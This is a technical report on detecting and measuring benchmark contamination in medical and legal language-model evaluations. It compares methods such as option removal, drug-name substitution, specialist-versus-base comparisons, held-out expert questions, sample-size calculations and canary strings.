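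This comparison still cannot detect a leak that all the models share, because a question that every model answers correctly contributes nothing to it. All 12 models were right on 1,162 of the 2,576 questions (45%). Some of those questions may be easy, and others may have leaked into every model's training data.

### Removing the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the same 2,576 questions without answer options and had the judge compare each free-text answer with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 points for the smaller and 37.6 for the larger, while the general models lost between 23.9 and 36.8. The table shows the loss in points on each benchmark for the three models that lost the most overall.

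| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medbullets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 42.4 | 40.4 | 28.4 | 40.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 35.9 | 41.4 | 32.3 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.7 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of 12 models | 28.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 31.3 |

A model that has memorized a question and the text of its answer can give that answer without seeing the options. If memorized answers explained MedGemma's scores, it should have lost less than other models when the options were removed, so its large loss is not a clear sign of contamination. A leak could produce such a loss only if the model had learned the letter of the answer, or if it could recognize the right option but not recall it.

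Practice with multiple-choice questions is a simpler explanation. According to the June 2026 audit of contamination tests, MedGemma was trained on the official training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA, so it had plenty of practice choosing between options written by the same sources. On Medbullets, whose questions are not in those splits, MedGemma 4B lost only as much as the average model, and two general models lost more than MedGemma 27B. With 303 questions, though, part of this difference could be due to chance.

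Some of the loss comes from questions that no model could answer without the options, however it was trained, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. Without the options, the MedGemma models also used only about 180 and 210 tokens per question, including the prompt, while every other model used at least 390. Less written reasoning could account for part of their larger loss. Bad grading is an unlikely cause, since a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 49.

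### Changing drug names and case names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names in exam questions with brand names, which changed the wording but not the medicine. Lisinopril, for example, might become Zestril. Physicians checked the edited questions, and the resulting test, RABBITS, had 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Accuracy fell by 4% on average (range 1% to 10%). The general model Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so they knew the names. Gallifant and colleagues suggested that the models had partly memorized the benchmarks.

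The study's own search of training data doesn't support memorization as the cause of the fall in scores. The search checked Dolma, a public training collection, for runs of eight words from the questions, and counted 99.2% of MedQA's test questions as contaminated, compared with 34.1% for MedMCQA. If memorization were the cause, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, but they fell more on MedMCQA. The 99.2% figure is also doubtful, because eight-word runs match many stock phrases in descriptions of patients.

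Gallifant and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo trained only on Dolma. Its score stayed the same on MedQA and fell by 3 points on MedMCQA. But it answered only 31% of the MedQA questions correctly, not much better than guessing, so that score had little room to fall. The drop on MedMCQA amounts to about ten questions. A more likely explanation for the whole result is that training text uses generic names more often than brand names, so models are better trained to reason with generic names.

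A legal version of this test can separate knowledge of a source from dependence on it. CaseHOLD is a benchmark in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses the statement that describes the ruling in a cited case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested the model Jev 1.14 on it in several forms:

| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Original passage | 78.8 |
| Case names and citations replaced with fictitious ones | 77.1 |
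| Citation of the case removed | 78.3 |
| Only the citation | 45.3 |

Guessing would score 20, so Jev can clearly recall many of the cases from their citations alone. Yet hiding the citation barely lowered its score. If its training data included these opinions, as it probably did, this exposure added at most a point or two. However, the test would not show whether Jev recognized a passage from its other wording.

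### Replacing the right answer

Other researchers replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that has only memorized which option goes with a question should fail, while one that can rule out the remaining options should still succeed. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested six general models this way on 68 MedQA questions, and *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* used the same substitution in a physics exam.

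For specialist models, the most useful version comes from Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. Their 21 models include MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size from the family on which MedGemma is built. The researchers changed the questions in two further ways. When a question listed several statements and offered combinations such as "1 and 2" as options, they removed the combinations and asked for all the true statements. When a question had options such as "A and B are correct", they asked for all the correct options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, before and after each change.

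| Change | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer replaced with "none" | 74.6 → 15.7 | 76.4 → 14.5 |
| Model must list all true statements | 68.1 → 46.1 | 70.1 → 13.7 |
| Model must list all correct options | 63.6 → 21.6 | 66.7 → 24.7 |

Replacing the right answer with "none" lowered the scores of MedGemma and its base model about equally, so there is no sign that MedGemma's medical training added memorized answers. The size of the drop doesn't measure memorization in the base model either, because both models chose "none" less often than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. On the Polish versions, another medical model, MediPhi, chose "none" so often that it scored about 60% on the altered questions, roughly twice its score on most of the originals. The test therefore measures a model's tendency to choose "none" as much as its knowledge.

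When the models had to list the true statements, MedGemma, the specialist, lost 56 points and Gemma lost 22, although they had started almost level. On questions that the researchers turned into open ones, MedGemma averaged 43.3% across all the exams and Gemma 46.8%. Medical training seems to have made MedGemma less able to handle changes in the form of a question. That is consistent with its large loss when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, and it leaves less need for contamination as an explanation.

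### Specialists and their base models

If medical training exposed a model to leaked exam questions that its base model had not seen, the medical model should do better on those exams, but in 2024 many did not. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Lipton and Oberst, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on medical questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in 49.8%. An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), covers ten medical models and adds questions about clinical notes. On the clinical-note questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons and lost 56.7%.

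These results are evidence against large inflation from the medical stage of training, at least in models of that generation, but the scores could still be inflated. Questions that leaked into the general pretraining data raise both models' scores, so their effect cancels out in the comparison. The gain from a leak in the medical data could also be hidden if the model lost other useful knowledge or skills during the same training.

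In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the effect of leaks by testing models on recent clinical cases, 140 from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). The table compares each medical model's accuracy with that of the chat version of its general counterpart.

| Medical model | General counterpart | *JAMA* cases | *NEJM* cases |
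|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4 vs 65.0 | 74.1 vs 74.6 |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9 vs 45.7 | 56.5 vs 43.5 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 49.3 vs 45.7 | 38.9 vs 43.5 |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B | 53.6 vs 52.1 | 46.7 vs 46.4 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9 vs 52.1 | 37.2 vs 46.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9 vs 57.1 | 30.0 vs 64.3 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 12.9 vs 44.3 | 4.9 vs 26.8 |

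The OpenBioLLM models look the most suspicious. According to Dorfner and colleagues, they had the best results at the time on US licensing questions, but on these cases the larger model only matched Llama 3 and the smaller one did far worse. The developers have not disclosed the training data. Leaked exam questions could explain this pattern, but so could heavy training on one style of question that made the models forget other things.

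The lowest scores probably come from models failing to give usable answers. Guessing would score far more than 4.9% on a multiple-choice test, so Meditron-7B must often have failed in this way. The researchers had to rearrange their prompt before it produced anything comprehensible. Lasik and colleagues found a similar problem in a later model from the same family, Meditron3-70B, which averaged 16.8% on the Polish exams with one set of instructions and 55.8% with another. Published scores for the same model can differ widely even on MedQA, where *MedPsy* lists MedGemma 27B at 83.3% and Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 92.0%. That 8.7-point difference is several times the 1.5 points of possible inflation estimated from the reconstruction test.

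Med42 is the clearest success for medical training, with a lead of 13 points on the *NEJM* cases. It may have learned useful medicine, but the cases were free on the web, so its training data could also have included some of them. Dorfner and colleagues point out that such exposure can't explain why other medical models did worse than their general counterparts. The medical models start from general ones, so both have been trained on any case in the general pretraining data.

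*M-QALM* (2024) reports that models tuned on medical multiple-choice questions improved on test sets they had not trained on. The researchers read through the questions that only the tuned models got right and found that similar questions in the tuning data could explain about 60% of the improvement. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of near copies and semantic duplicates, because a model may not have needed the similar question to answer correctly. Some of the similar questions presumably also taught the models medicine that they could use elsewhere.

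### Old and new questions

A comparison of old and new questions comes closest to a direct test of inflation. A fall in the specialist's score alone is ambiguous, since the new questions may simply be harder, so the comparison should include the base model:

extra inflation = (specialist's old score − its new score) − (base model's old score − its new score)

Suppose a medical model scores 88% on old questions and 80% on new ones, while its base model scores 82% and 78%. The medical model falls by 8 points and the base model by 4, so the estimated inflation from specialist training is 4 points. If the new questions are harder for both models, subtracting the base model's drop removes most of that effect, along with most of any inflation the medical model inherited from its base. The estimate still includes the effects of both leaked questions and practice on the old test's style, and it assumes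 that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points.

Several of the comparisons below include some of these four scores for a specialist model, but none includes all four. Nananukul and Kejriwal's scores allow one such comparison, because Medbullets questions are newer than MedQA's and in the same style.

| Model | MedQA | Medbullets | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
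| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 69.3% | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 77.2% | 14.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4% | 63.0% | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 72.3% | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 79.2% | 10.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 82.5% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 89.1% | 5.6 |

MedGemma 4B's score fell the most of the 14 models, but each fall has a margin of error of about 5 points, so its fall can't be distinguished from those of several small general models. MedGemma 27B's score fell less than those of some general models with similar MedQA scores. The full calculation isn't possible because the study didn't include the Gemma 3 base models.

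The most likely reason for these falls is that the Medbullets questions are harder. Every model did worse on them, and the weaker models mostly lost more, as one would expect on a harder test. Medbullets is also not really unseen, since all of these models came out after its questions were posted. Outdated answers in MedQA would lower the old score and hide some inflation, but this effect is probably small. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the official answers to 612 questions from the four benchmarks, most of which the models had found difficult, it judged 22 answers wrong but only 3 outdated.

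The Polish exams include newer questions. Lasik and colleagues plotted scores on the English versions of the medical and dental finals by year, up to 2026, and saw no visible decline in the most recent exams. They also gave six models a quiz that asks them to pick out the original wording of an exam question from altered versions. A model that has read the exam should recognize the original more often. For MedGemma 27B, the estimated contamination was between 6.6% and 15.5% for the 2015 exams and between 4.7% and 9.5% for the 2026 exams. For Meditron3-70B, it was 9.5% for 2015 and between 11% and 13% for 2026. The 2026 exams appeared after these models, so the quiz gives estimates of this size even when there is no contamination.

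The same may not be true of US or Indian questions, because MedQA and MedMCQA can be downloaded with answers, while answers to the Polish questions are harder to find online. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for 194 questions from the 2023 medical final and found the question on 169 pages but the correct answer on only 36, because many preparation sites keep the answers behind a paywall. They found no page with both a question and its answer for the specialist doctors' exam. The Polish examiners also reuse questions or vary them slightly from year to year, which could hide a decline in scores on new exams.

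*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces exam questions with cases collected every week from online medical communities where verified doctors reply. A language model grades each answer against criteria taken from the doctor's advice. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after the end of their training data, by at most 3.99%. The models tested included medical models from the MedGemma and Baichuan families. The best of these, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6% overall, compared with 39.2% for the top model, GPT-5.2.

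Yan and colleagues present the falls in scores as confirmation of a widespread risk of contamination, but they also mention that medical knowledge changes. A model whose training ended in 2024 can't have been trained on a guideline from 2025, so its score could fall on newer cases even if contamination hadn't inflated its earlier score. Giving the models relevant medical documents recovered much of the lost performance, which is at least as consistent with missing medical knowledge as with contamination. The newer cases might also be harder. The 32 falls are not independent findings, because the models answered the same pool of cases. If contamination contributed, its effect was at most small on this test, where open answers and detailed grading make memorized phrases less useful.

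Bar exams provide new legal questions every year. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a specialist model for Japanese law built on the general model Qwen3.8-27B. The developers first ran the untuned model on the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, which has 77 questions and 175 points. The exams from 2019 to 2024 had been online with their answers for years, while the 2026 exam had been public only since the middle of that year. The model did no better on the oldest exams.

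That result doesn't rule out a moderate leak. Repeated runs of the same system on one exam paper differed by 10 to 16 points, or 6% to 9% of the maximum, and the differences between years were about as large. The exam also seems to vary in difficulty, since the pass mark was 93 points in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026. The specialist can't be compared in the same way on all the papers, because it trained on its own answers to the 2019–2023 exams, while the developers reserved the three later papers for testing.

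Newly written questions would avoid the changes in difficulty if they closely matched the old ones. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) does this for tax law with a synthetic test set that keeps the legal structure of SARA, a public benchmark. Testing a specialist model and its base model on both the old and new versions would give all four scores in the formula.

### Exam scores and clinical performance

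Even if no questions have leaked, a score can mislead if exam questions have little to do with clinical work. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores correlated most strongly with clinical performance, with a rank correlation of 0.59. A correlation of 1 would mean that MedQA and the clinical tasks rank the models in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.79 on average.

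The figure of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical work. Two thirds of the "clinical" results also came from multiple-choice questions, some of them from board exams. MedQA scores predicted performance on board exams and diagnosis fairly well, but predicted communication with patients and extracting information from records much less well. Scores on the maths problems in GSM8K had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, the same as MedMCQA scores. Much of what these benchmarks predict may therefore be general ability.

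The calculation is also quite rough. Each clinical task covered only 3.6 models on average, and with three models a rank correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Kim and Yoon estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores from the published ones because nobody had published the rest.

The correlation can't measure how much leaked questions inflate scores. If leaks added 10 points to every model's MedQA score, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Leaks that helped some models more than others would lower the correlation, but so would any real difference between passing exams and treating patients. Models tuned for medicine did not perform substantially better on the clinical tasks than general models of comparable size. Kim and Yoon suggest overfitting to exam-style training data as a possible reason. The clinical studies date from 2023 to early 2025,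 so they don't include MedGemma or other recent specialist models.

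## Held-out questions written by experts

Researchers can measure score inflation by comparing old and new questions only if the new ones are unseen and as hard as the old ones. Held-out questions, which their writers keep out of public circulation and training data, can meet both conditions, but they are expensive to write and hard to keep secret.

To measure how far a MedQA score is inflated, researchers need held-out questions that match MedQA in topic, style and difficulty. They can ignore MedQA and write better questions if they only want to measure how much medicine a model knows. The best-known expert-written tests are designed to measure medical knowledge, not to match MedQA, so a low score on one of them is not evidence that a MedQA score is inflated.

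### Four tests and what they keep private

GPQA's multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web freely. Experts in the right field scored 65%, or 74% without the questions they later identified as flawed. The Diamond subset has 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

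*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question. The prizes total $500,000, or $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, excluding reviewers' time. The organizers also hold back a private set to check for overfitting to the public questions, and they made a second private set from late contributions.

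A private question set helps outsiders only if someone publishes scores on it. Scale AI's web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, last updated in August 2025, gave no private scores. On the public questions, the best model in Phan and colleagues' original comparison scored 13.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, with another Claude model answering where Fable declined. Most of that rise is surely real progress, but without private scores outsiders can't tell how much came from exposure to the public questions.

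Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA*, the medical test in this group, from existing questions. They collected 37,543 questions from freely accessible sources, including material for US licensing and specialty board exams, and kept 4,460 of the hardest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them and wrote additional wrong options, and licensed physicians reviewed the results. Each reworded question still has the same meaning as one on the web.

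Zuo and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure the risk of leakage before and after the rewording. The ROUGE-L similarity between its explanations and those in the sources fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. They also report that its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from about 10²¹⁸ to 10²⁴⁷. Values this large suggest that the calculation did not adjust for text length, so the rise may reflect longer answers.

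GSM1k, a set of new maths problems modelled on GSM8K, is closer to a true held-out counterpart. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) reports that GSM1k's creators published 50 problems and planned to release the rest at the end of 2025, or earlier if the best open models scored over 95%.

| Test | Origin of the questions | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Written by scientists for the test | 448 questions |
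| HLE | Written by specialists for the test | 2,500 questions, but not two further sets |
| MedXpertQA | Existing exam questions, reworded by models | 4,460 questions |
| GSM1k | Written to match GSM8K | 50 of more than 1,000 problems at first |

### Writing new questions

To build a held-out version of MedQA, the organizers would first count how often each topic and question type appears in the original. If a tenth of its questions are about drug side effects, a tenth of the new ones should be too. The organizers would then recruit practising doctors and assign each a share of the new questions to write.

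Experts who avoid the question banks can still write semantic duplicates of their items, because they learned from the same classic cases. For example, a doctor writing a question about side effects might describe a woman who develops a dry cough after starting lisinopril. The doctor has copied nothing, but this is one of the best-known side effects in medicine, and almost any question bank has an item about it.

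HLE's rules required original work or a substantial synthesis of published information, and some contributors drew on their own unpublished experiments. Specialists can do the equivalent by starting from recent work, such as a patient a doctor has treated or a contract a lawyer has negotiated, and removing identifying details. This makes the questions more original, but also less like those in a test full of classic cases. A held-out twin of such a test therefore has to include some standard facts and ask about them in new ways.

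Writers should also work without a language model. A model can reproduce questions from its training data, and the provider of a commercial model receives every draft entered into it. Haimes and colleagues used no language models to write their questions, so that no model's tendencies would influence the test.

### Review by a second expert

A second expert should answer each question before seeing the official answer. If the two answers differ, the question's writer can defend the official one and a third expert can decide. This takes time, but a lighter review can miss wrong answers. HLE's reviewers, for example, did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

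Phan and colleagues later audited samples of 200 questions and gave the question writers a chance to reply. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Some reviewers did not know of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. One reviewer's disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a question.

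Physicians also found many problems in MedXpertQA's reworded questions. In the text part, 399 questions had options that did not apply, and 73 had inconsistent information. The reviewers corrected most of the flagged questions and deleted 223 across both parts.

### Searching for each question

The organizers should then look for every question on the web and in open training collections. They can run exact, soft and embedding searches of the collections on their own computers. A web search sends the query to another company, so entering short distinctive fragments is safer than entering the whole question.

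HLE's organizers gave the questions to models with and without web search, picked out those that a model answered correctly only with search, and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. This filter suits a test of rare knowledge, but it would be a mistake in a new test meant to match MedQA. Most facts in a licensing exam are easy to look up, so removing those questions would make the new test harder than the old one. Writers of such a test should search for the question itself rather than the fact it tests.

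### Matching the difficulty

HLE's contributors also had to submit questions that current models got wrong. A short-answer question passed only if every model in the check got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. This selection keeps the test difficult but makes it useless for measuring score inflation, because the models would score lower on the new questions even if they had never seen the old ones.

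TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shows how selecting questions that a model got wrong can affect scores. Its creators kept one group of questions because a version of GPT-3 had answered them incorrectly, then wrote a second group without that filter. Haimes and colleagues found that related GPT-3 models did significantly better on the second group.

The organizers could better compare the difficulty of old and new questions by mixing them in one exam for medical students and comparing the shares answered correctly. The students may have practised on the same preparation sites, which would make the old questions look too easy. They should therefore mark any question they recognize so that the organizers can leave it out of the comparison.

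### Storage and scoring

The safest way to use a private test is to run the model on a computer that the test's owners control. Many medical models, including MedGemma and Meditron, can be downloaded, so this is easier for specialist models than for the leading commercial ones. The owners should publish only total scores and limit how often a developer can submit a model. Otherwise, a developer who gets a score for each of 50 versions can choose the one that happens to suit the test, without ever seeing a question.

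Commercial models usually run on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the questions there. *ARC-AGI*, a test of abstract reasoning, has a private set of questions for official results. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

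Some AI companies may have received HLE's private questions. Before submission, an automatic check ran each question on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-4o compared the responses with the official answer. If the private questions went through the same check, all three companies received them and OpenAI also received the answers, though the companies did not necessarily train on them.

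A contract that forbids a company to keep the held-out questions reduces the risk that it will train on them, though outsiders have to trust the company to comply. The benchmark's owners can also divide the questions into batches and treat each batch as public once they have sent it to a company. They should mark the answers themselves, which is easy with multiple-choice questions, so that the company receives only the questions. The company could still have a strong model answer them and train on the questions and those answers.

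Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Publishing a sample of questions, such as GSM1k's 50 problems, partly solves this. Haimes and colleagues compared those 50 with GSM8K and found that a classifier could tell the two sets apart slightly but significantly better than chance. Owners can also let independent experts inspect the whole set in confidence, and publish old batches after retiring them. If owners publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file at the start, anyone can later confirm that the released questions are the ones they used.

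### Building a twin of an existing test

Haimes and colleagues use the term "retro-holdout" for a twin that researchers write after the original benchmark's release. They built one for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, using only the questions that had not been filtered with GPT-3. For each new question, they recommend picking an original at random and imitating its topic and sentence structure without copying it. In medicine, this could easily produce questions with the same meaning as the originals, so the writer would need to change the fact that decides the answer.

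A twin has to pass four checks:

1. Models from before the original's release score about the same on both sets.
2. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both sets cannot tell which set a new example comes from.
3. People who see two original questions and one new one cannot pick out the new one.
4. The questions in the new set are about as similar to each other as a random selection from the combined sets would be.

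The table gives the results of the first three checks.

| Check | Result | Expected for identical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference, GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Score difference, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Score difference, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 53.7% | 50% |
| People's accuracy | 31.3% | 33.3% |

The twin also passed the fourth check, with a p-value of about 7%, above the 5% threshold. Some of the 20 newer models scored up to 16 points lower on the twin than on the original.

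The evidence that the sets are equally hard is weaker than the four passes suggest. A pass means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and for two of the three older models the uncertainty was 7 or 8 points. Haimes and colleagues also point out that old models' scores might not show a difference in difficulty, just as a primary school pupil might get the same marks on two maths tests even if one of them ended with university questions. In medicine, general models from before MedQA's release in 2020 can answer so few exam questions that their scores would be of little use for comparing difficulty. BioMedLM, which was trained on PubMed, might be more useful.

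Computing for all the experiments cost less than $1,000, and testing a single model cost $1 to $50. Most of the expense is the experts' time, because a first draft is very unlikely to pass all four checks. Haimes and colleagues have applied the full method only to this category, so it is untested for medical or legal exams.

### Official exams

Examiners already pay experts to write and review new questions every year, so an exam held after a model's training data ends is the cheapest source of unseen questions. The candidates' results show how hard it was. But the questions can enter training data as soon as they appear online, so researchers have to test models quickly. They also have to check for recycled questions, which the Polish medical examiners use regularly. A single exam may be too short to detect small gaps. If a model scores 85% on one exam with 77 questions, as in the multiple-choice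 part of the Japanese bar exam, a second exam of the same length could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more.

Older exams can also be useful if they have rarely been copied. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *PersianMedQA*, collected 20,785 questions from Iranian medical residency exams held over 14 years. They give three reasons to believe that models had not trained on them:

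- The questions came from official PDF files instead of web pages that are easy to crawl.
- Web searches for a random sample of fewer than 50 questions found "minimal overlap".
- Models did about as well on the 2023 and 2024 exams as on earlier ones.

None of these is strong evidence. Developers can extract text from PDFs. Even if a search for 50 questions had found none online, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of the whole set online would be 6%, or about 300 of the 5,236 test questions. With two matches, the limit would be 12%. Finding none in a search for 300 questions would lower it to 1%.

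The comparison by year has a similar weakness. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues write that the 2023 and 2024 exams are newer than the training data of most models they tested, but the two strongest models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025 and could have trained on them. Scores also fell on the 2020 and 2021 exams, probably because those were harder, so a change in difficulty could hide a moderate leak. The dataset is now public and has an official training split, so the original safeguards no longer keep newer models from training on it.

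### Tests generated from new text

A program can also make a test from recent documents without any expert. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, developed a method that works in four steps:

1. Extract important terms from the abstracts of papers in a field.
2. Find sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each term.
3. Cut each sentence off just before a technical word.
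4. Check how high the model ranks the missing word among all possible next tokens.

One of the experts' sentences, about data efficiency in reinforcement learning, ends with "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". The result is the rank the model gives that word, so it is 1 if "Replay" is the most likely token and 41 if 40 other tokens are more likely. The final score is the average rank across all sentences, excluding the highest and lowest 20% of ranks.

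To check the method, Sharma and colleagues wrote 281 similar items by hand from a textbook on deep learning. Across six models, scores on the automatic test correlated at 0.99 with scores on the handwritten one. Scores on a second test, written by Claude Sonnet 4, correlated at 0.91 with those on the handwritten test. With only six models, the 95% intervals are about 0.91 to 1.00 for the first correlation and 0.38 to 0.99 for the second. In physics, biology and economics, they compared the automatic test only with one written by Claude.

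The two highly correlated tests are also of the same kind. A model that can complete sentences from medical papers has learned their vocabulary, but it may not be able to choose a treatment. Sharma and colleagues also used papers from RedPajama, which some of the models may well have seen, although using new documents would make the method resistant to contamination. The method seems most useful for tracking what a specialist model learns during training, using test documents published after its training data ends.

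### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model scores 85% on an old test and 80% on an equally hard new one. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding one that exists (the power). For two separate sets with *n* questions each,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For scores of 85% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 questions in each set. The table shows other gaps from a starting score of 85%.

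| Gap | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,270 |
| 3 points | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 900 |
| 10 points | 250 |
| 15 points | 120 |
| 20 points | 70 |

The old test is often larger than the new one, which makes a gap between the two scores a little easier to detect. Researchers need about 730 new questions to detect a gap of 5 points when comparing against MedQA's 1,273. With 200 new questions, they can reliably detect a gap of about 9 points or more, and with 100, about 13 or more.

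A small held-out set can still rule out severe inflation. If a model scores 85% on both MedQA and 200 equally hard new questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the scores is about ±5 points, so inflation of 10 points is very unlikely.

Small sets are also better for comparing two models than for comparing two tests, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose a specialist scores 85% on 200 new questions and its base model scores 78%. If only the specialist is right on 22 questions and only the base model is right on 8, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give 7%, which is not significant.

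Measuring the inflation that specialist training adds still takes many questions, because researchers have to compare the specialist's lead on the old test with its lead on the new one. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, detecting a 5-point difference between the two leads takes about 940 questions in each set.

### Looking up answers during the test

A model with web search can find a public question during the test. This can inflate its score in the same way as contamination, but it is not contamination, because the question need not be in the training data. If a search finds the official answer to 10% of the questions, and the model would otherwise have got 60% of those right, its score rises by 4 percentage points.

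Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE as well as papers and blogs that discuss it. GPQA has the same problem. Non-experts with web access scored 34% on it before the questions were public, but anyone who searches for a question today may find it with its answer.

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to turn off web access. If they are testing how well a model uses search, they can instead block sites that host the benchmark and check the model's search history for copies they missed. Private questions are even safer, though a model that searches the web may send parts of them to a search company.

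### Wrong answers in new tests

Experts make mistakes, and users have had less time to find them in a new test. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts check all 2,500 public HLE questions and had several models attempt each one as a further check. They accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some flaws were in the wording or the explanation, and an uncertain question may be correct, so it doesn't follow that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

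The scores of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on average after the revision, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. Some of the gain could come from using models in the review, because reviewers were more likely to notice a disputed question when models agreed on a different answer. But the experts made the final decisions, and a gain this large suggests that many of the original answers were wrong.

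Errors in the official answers can look like contamination. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90% of the questions on two equally hard tests and gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. If 2% of the official answers are wrong in the old test and 7% in the new one, the model scores 88.2% and 83.7%. The 4.5-point gap comes entirely from the wrong official answers. Comparing the specialist with its base model removes most of this effect, because both lose marks on the same questions. Researchers should also review the questions in both tests where strong models agree with each other but not with the official answer, along with a random sample of the rest.

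## Canary strings and other markers in test files

Benchmark owners can't control where copies of their published test questions go, but they can mark the files before publishing them. A marker can help developers keep the questions out of training data, or help outsiders show that a model has trained on them. The simplest marker is a canary string, a unique random string placed in benchmark files. More elaborate markers, such as planted questions and watermarked wording, leave a trace in a model trained on them that a statistical test can detect. None of these markers helps much with questions that were already public.

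### How a canary string works

The best-known canary comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. It consists of a short warning against training on benchmark data and a globally unique identifier (GUID), a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are more than 10³⁶ possible codes, so unrelated text almost certainly won't contain the same one by chance.

*BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, recommends putting a canary in the main evaluation code and in every public file of prompts or questions. This may not be enough if a program later splits a file into separate questions, because only the piece containing the string stays marked. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of medical physics calculations, avoids this problem by including a canary in every item.

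Before training, a developer searches the corpus for the canary string and drops every document that contains it. Unlike a search for the questions, this can work for benchmarks the developer has never heard of. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench code in their own strings so that a filter for that code would catch them too.

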